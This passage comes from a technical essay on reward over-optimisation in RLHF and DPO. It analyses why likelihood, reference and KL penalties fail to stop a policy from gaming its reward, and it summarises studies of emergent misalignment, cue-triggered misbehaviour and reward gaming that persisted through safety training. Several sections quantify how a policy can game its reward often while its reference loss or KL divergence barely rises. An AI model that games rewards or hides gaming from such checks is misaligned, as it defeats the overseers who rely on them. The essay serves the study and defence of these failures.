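Other recent work has tested the likelihood term in practice. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights for the term from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result at 0.03. At a weight of 0.5, the term was already about as large as the DPO loss when training began. *Reg-DPO* (2025) found that the term made training a video generator more stable. *LookAlike* (2025), which generates plausible wrong answers for mathematics tests, reports that the gradients of the two losses can conflict and that alternating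 the losses gave more consistent results than adding them.

### Training that the theorem does not cover

The derivation produces a likelihood loss on answers to the prompts in the preference data. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from InstructGPT's loss on pretraining text, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a pretraining term to limit over-optimisation.

InstructGPT also differs from RPO in that its reward model is already fixed when reinforcement learning starts, so adding a likelihood loss does not make the reward model any more pessimistic. In RPO, the policy and its implied reward function change together, so the likelihood term affects both.

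If people can judge new answers during training, in theory the likelihood term changes sign. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Xie and colleagues for an online method that subtracts the term. Subtracting it encourages the policy to try less familiar answers so that people can correct its mistakes. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) similarly uses pessimism for fixed data and optimism for online data.

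Fixed data also have a drawback. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found that RPO did better than PPO, which over-optimised its reward model, but worse than the paper's own reinforcement-learning method. It attributes this weaker result partly to the fact that RPO cannot explore new responses.

The theorem also defines quality by the raters' preferences. If raters consistently favour flattery, the "true" reward includes flattery, and a policy that flatters has a small gap by the theorem's measure. The preferred answers will also contain more flattery, so the likelihood term will reinforce it. Unreliable raters are a different problem, because their choices may not follow the assumed model at all. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that DPO was especially prone to over-optimisation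 with unreliable comparisons, and that a KL coefficient large enough to prevent this also blocked useful changes.

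## Why a reference loss cannot stop gaming outside its data

The guarantee for likelihood terms applies only to answers that the preference data cover. For other answers, a reference loss can fail completely, and increasing its weight may not help.

### A parameter missing from the reference loss

In the one-parameter example, the reference loss worked because the parameter that did the damage, θ, also appeared in the reference loss. Suppose the component has a second parameter, φ, that the reference loss leaves out:

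proxy reward: θ + φ

true value: θ − θ²/2 − φ/10

reference loss: θ²/2

The combined gradient for θ is −1 + λθ, so θ still converges to 1/λ. The gradient for φ is −1 whatever λ is, so with a learning rate of 0.1, φ grows by 0.1 with every update, without limit. If λ is 1, the true value peaks at about 0.34 after 11 updates, falls back to zero after 50 and reaches −0.5 after 100. The reference loss settles at 0.5, as it would without φ.

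Raising λ makes the result worse. At λ = 4, θ stops at 0.25 while φ grows as before, and the true value after 100 updates is −0.78. Limiting the reference loss also fails, because even a limit of zero, which holds θ at zero, does not constrain φ.

In the warehouse example, φ could be a correction that the forecaster adds on public holidays. If the warehouse was closed on holidays last year, the reference data contain no holidays. If the profit simulation includes them, training can keep raising the holiday forecast as long as doing so increases the simulated profit.

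Regret also fails to penalize some errors, such as the exaggerated forecasts that led to the right supplier, but a prediction loss can correct those. For φ, however, only the proxy has a slope, and engineers distrust the proxy.

### A model that can tell the inputs apart

Few real parameters are as separate as φ, but a large model can treat reference inputs and task inputs differently, as in the earlier example of flattery. If it is flexible enough, it can predict web pages as well as possible and still earn the highest possible proxy reward on customers' requests. It then has the lowest possible value of both losses, whatever the weight:

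min (L_down + λ · L_ref) = min L_down + λ · min L_ref

This equation holds if the two losses use different kinds of input and the model's behaviour on one kind does not constrain its behaviour on the other. Real models meet these conditions only approximately, but InstructGPT still needed a KL term even with pretraining text in the objective, which fits the argument.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar switch in a proof about KL penalties. The proof concerns an ideal predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data and favours those with short programs. For each program that predicts how trusted people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts actions that pursue the proxy reward, so no past data can distinguish the two.

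If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the predictor must give at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its weight to programs that switch. A policy that pursues the reward after the event then diverges from the predictor by at most about 69 nats over its lifetime, however long. More training data help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. Programs that agree on all the reference data have the same reference loss, so that loss cannot distinguish them.

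#### Tests with language models

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether real language models separate inputs like this. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programming tasks answered with insecure code, mixed with ordinary requests answered well. Then they asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly.

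In every mixture with up to 90 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The researchers then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the programming tasks. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3 and 31.2 per cent. The bad answers ranged over many subjects, so the instruction brought back broad misbehaviour, not just insecure code.

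The good examples in this experiment resemble reference data, and the insecure code stands in for a gameable reward. But the experiment used only supervised training, so it supports the argument about separable inputs without testing it in reinforcement learning.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar split after reinforcement learning. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the models had learned to game their rewards and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools. The result is analogous but does not test a likelihood term, because the safety training was RLHF and took place after the models had learned to game.

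*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that much current alignment training has the same weakness, because it concentrates on short exchanges with chat models and so does little to shape what an agent does over a long task.

### The price of gaming half the time

Engineers can make reference inputs harder to distinguish from task inputs by taking reference examples from the task itself, such as good answers to the same prompts. The likelihood loss is still a weak guard, because it hardly rises when a policy games the downstream loss only some of the time.

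Let π₀ be the policy before it learned to game. Suppose the new policy π games with probability α and otherwise answers as π₀ did. For every reference answer y,

π(y) ≥ (1 − α) · π₀(y)

−log π(y) ≤ −log π₀(y) + log(1/(1 − α))

If a policy games a fraction α of its answers, the reference loss therefore rises by at most ln(1/(1 − α)) per answer. For a policy that games half the time, this is about 0.69 nats. The limit doesn't depend on the answer's length, because the policy only has to choose once per answer whether to game. If gamed answers start with an unusual word, for example, the policy halves the probability of the usual first words and continues ordinary answers as before. Over a 500-token answer, the increase averages 0.0014 nats per token, which engineers could easily miss in the noise between batches. Gaming nine times out of ten adds at most 2.3 nats, or 0.0046 per token.

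How often gaming pays depends on the weight. Suppose a gamed answer earns G more reward than an ordinary one, and the code sums the reference loss over tokens. Gaming then changes the objective by αG + λ log(1 − α), which is highest at

α = 1 − λ/G

for any λ below G. If G is 2 and λ is 0.1, the best policy games 95 per cent of the time. A weight of 2 or more would stop the gaming, so the guard can work on shared prompts. If the code averages over 500 tokens, however, the same protection requires a weight of 1,000. A weight this heavy also suppresses any other new kind of answer that earns up to 2 points more, including better ones.

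A KL penalty can charge much more for the same behaviour. Suppose the frozen model is π₀ and gives one particular gamed answer a log-probability of −100. The policy now gives that answer half the time. The penalty averages log π − log π₀ over the policy's own answers:

gamed answer: log 0.5 + 100 = 99.3 nats

ordinary answer: log 0.5 = −0.7 nats

average: about 49 nats

With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, a divergence of 50 nats from the frozen model lowers the reward by about one point. The penalty depends on how rare the gaming was under the frozen model. If that model already flattered users in one answer out of 1,000, a policy that flatters them half the time in the same ways diverges from it by only about 2.8 nats.

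### Whether anchoring spreads beyond its data

Real networks share parameters between inputs, so reference examples can also affect behaviour on inputs outside the reference data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this sharing in language models. Narrow fine-tuning shifted the models' activations in overlapping directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts.

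To include this spread in the two-parameter example, suppose φ affects the reference loss slightly, so that the loss is (θ² + 0.01φ²)/2. Then φ no longer grows forever but stops at 100/λ. At λ = 1, φ stops at 100, which is still far too late, and the true value is −9.5. At λ = 100, φ stops at 1, but θ stops at 0.01 and the true value is about −0.09. No weight gives a positive true value, because the reference loss holds back the useful parameter a hundred times as strongly as the harmful one.

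Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) measured how far the effect of good examples spreads in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of subtly harmful answers. In one version they added 5 per cent harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them a much lower probability than an aligned model did. In another they added a KL penalty, computed on the fine-tuning data instead of the model's own answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions in the same field as the harmful data.

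| Harmful data | General: no guard | General: good examples | General: KL | Same field: no guard | Same field: good examples | Same field: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 6.6 |

The harmless examples cut misaligned answers to general questions by 94.3 per cent on average but made almost no difference to answers in the field of the harmful data. Kaczér and colleagues count both results as successes, because a company that sells fine-tuning may want its customers to be able to teach a model narrow behaviour. The second result is a failure for a guard against gaming, since gaming happens on the task the model is trained on. Even the first result may be due as much to the harmless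 examples covering similar questions as to their effect spreading to questions they didn't cover, because they came from a wide range of everyday requests.

The KL penalty reduced misbehaviour in the same field by 31 to 62 per cent, but it also blocked some useful learning. On algebra problems where the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings, the model with the penalty got at most 1 per cent right. With the good examples, the model got 33 to 38 per cent right, about as many as with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

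Kaczér and colleagues also alternated reinforcement learning on school mathematics with supervised batches of harmless examples. Accuracy was 93.7 per cent when the harmless examples made up 20 per cent of the data, compared with 90.7 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. The examples therefore did not slow learning, but the researchers did not measure gaming in this test.

Evidence from agents is mixed. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents kept 84 per cent of their gains from safety training after further training for helpfulness on tasks with simulated tools. That experiment trained for the two aims in sequence and had no reference loss. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that the relation between a task and its safe execution can be inherently more complex than that between the task and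 its execution alone. An agent may then learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely.

Spread is therefore only a tendency. It may protect a model in a short training run, before the model learns to treat reference inputs differently from others, but the combined loss still rewards learning that distinction wherever gaming lowers the downstream loss. Engineers would have to measure the spread for each system.

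### Limits of the KL penalty

Although a KL penalty applies to the policy's own answers, it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies on small reward models, while a larger reward model took the place of human judgement. As training moved a policy away from its starting point, its true score followed the curve

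R = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The true score rises to a peak and then falls. When Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different sizes, the runs followed the same curve but stopped earlier. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score without improving the answers, which widened the gap between the proxy and true scores. The researchers warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

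Cohen and colleagues also point out that a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. They produced such a change in a language model that played a teacher. An automatic judge rewarded the model for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and a hard limit capped its divergence from the frozen model at 20 nats per conversation. The policy learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point.

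The first few silences accounted for most of the 20 nats of divergence. After that, the frozen model also predicted more silence, so further silences added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats led to a milder form of the same behaviour. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained ones 89 per cent of the time with the 20-nat limit and 85 per cent with the 10-nat limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to count the total divergence, because the average per token shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

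Another weakness is that the frozen model only approximates the people whose behaviour it learned. Suppose they never take a certain harmful action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The model still fits their behaviour almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model will take the action once in 1,000 times and have no divergence from the model, although its divergence from the people is infinite.

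#### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The effect of a KL penalty also depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a bell curve, some policies can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the frozen model, even though their true quality is no better.

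Suppose the frozen model gives an answer overrated by more than t points with probability 1/t². A policy that gives an answer overrated by 1,000 points once in every 100 answers raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. A policy that gives an answer overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 answers raises its average reward by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, each policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats. A reference loss does no better against heavy tails, because gaming one answer in 100 raises it by at most 0.01 nats.

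Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no ceiling, the best policy improves without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The two open reward models they tested both looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, but producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Current reward models may therefore avoid the extreme failure, although the researchers doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as pass or fail, rules out this failure.

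### Remedies

#### Reference examples from the task

Reference data from the task itself worked well for news summaries, but the data have to match the task closely. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the harmful and harmless examples were all recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

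The choice of examples also matters. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, random harmless examples reduced misaligned answers to general questions by about 87 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for selected ones. Engineers could select examples against gaming in a similar way, but only if they already knew of an exploit. They would train a second model to use it, then keep the good answers to which that model assigns the lowest probability.

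#### Fresh data

New human judgements of the policy's latest answers can correct the reward where the policy has started to exploit it. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run into k equal stages, each with a new reward model. In their formula, this raises the final true score by b · d · log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that every new reward model is as reliable at the start of its stage as the first one was.

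Collecting more comparisons of the same kind helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the gain in true reward in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget in nats, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so increasing the budget beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the bound. Using ten times as many comparisons increases the useful budget to 11.0 nats but raises the bound by only 12 per cent. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, the predicted dependence on M fitted the results well.

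The bound assumes that researchers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about the answers' rewards. Collecting judgements during training has the advantage that researchers can choose comparisons in response to what the policy has just learned, but the bound does not cover comparisons chosen this way.

Engineers can refresh the reference data, but the system may distort the new records. A warehouse can't sell more crates than it has. If a forecaster that games its score keeps the warehouse nearly empty, new sales records will show low demand, and retraining on them will make the low forecasts look accurate. To avoid this, engineers would have to include unfilled orders in the records or keep using data from before the forecaster was installed.

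#### Audits of the policy's own answers

People can also check the policy's outputs. If it games half the time, a random sample of five answers has a 97 per cent chance of containing a gamed one, even though the reference loss has risen by only 0.0014 nats per token. If it games 1 per cent of the time, a sample of 299 answers has a 95 per cent chance of containing one. Finding the rare, enormous rewards in the heavy-tailed example would take about 300,000 random answers, but reviewers can find them much sooner by reading the highest-scoring answers first. All of this assumes that reviewers recognise gaming when they see it.

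An audit can also miss misbehaviour if it uses the wrong inputs, as happened with the standard questions in the insecure-code experiment. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know the harmful training data is unlikely to guess a cue like the coding instruction. Some cues were very hard to predict. For example, some models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in roleplay also adopted the unwanted character when told never to do so.

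Engineers who audit a policy for gaming are in a better position because they know which prompts they used in reinforcement learning and can start with those. If people will use the model for long tasks that involve tools, the engineers still need to test those tasks separately.

#### A policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the frozen model with a more cautious one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted people gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and zero, the cautious model gives it zero, and a policy with a finite KL divergence from the cautious model can never take it. When the cautious model's probabilities add up to less than one, it asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

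If the true model of the trusted people is among those considered, limiting the policy's KL divergence from the cautious model is at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from the people themselves. The policy could still need to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations. In theory these requests become rare over time, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest a group of separately trained models as a possible start, but are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic.
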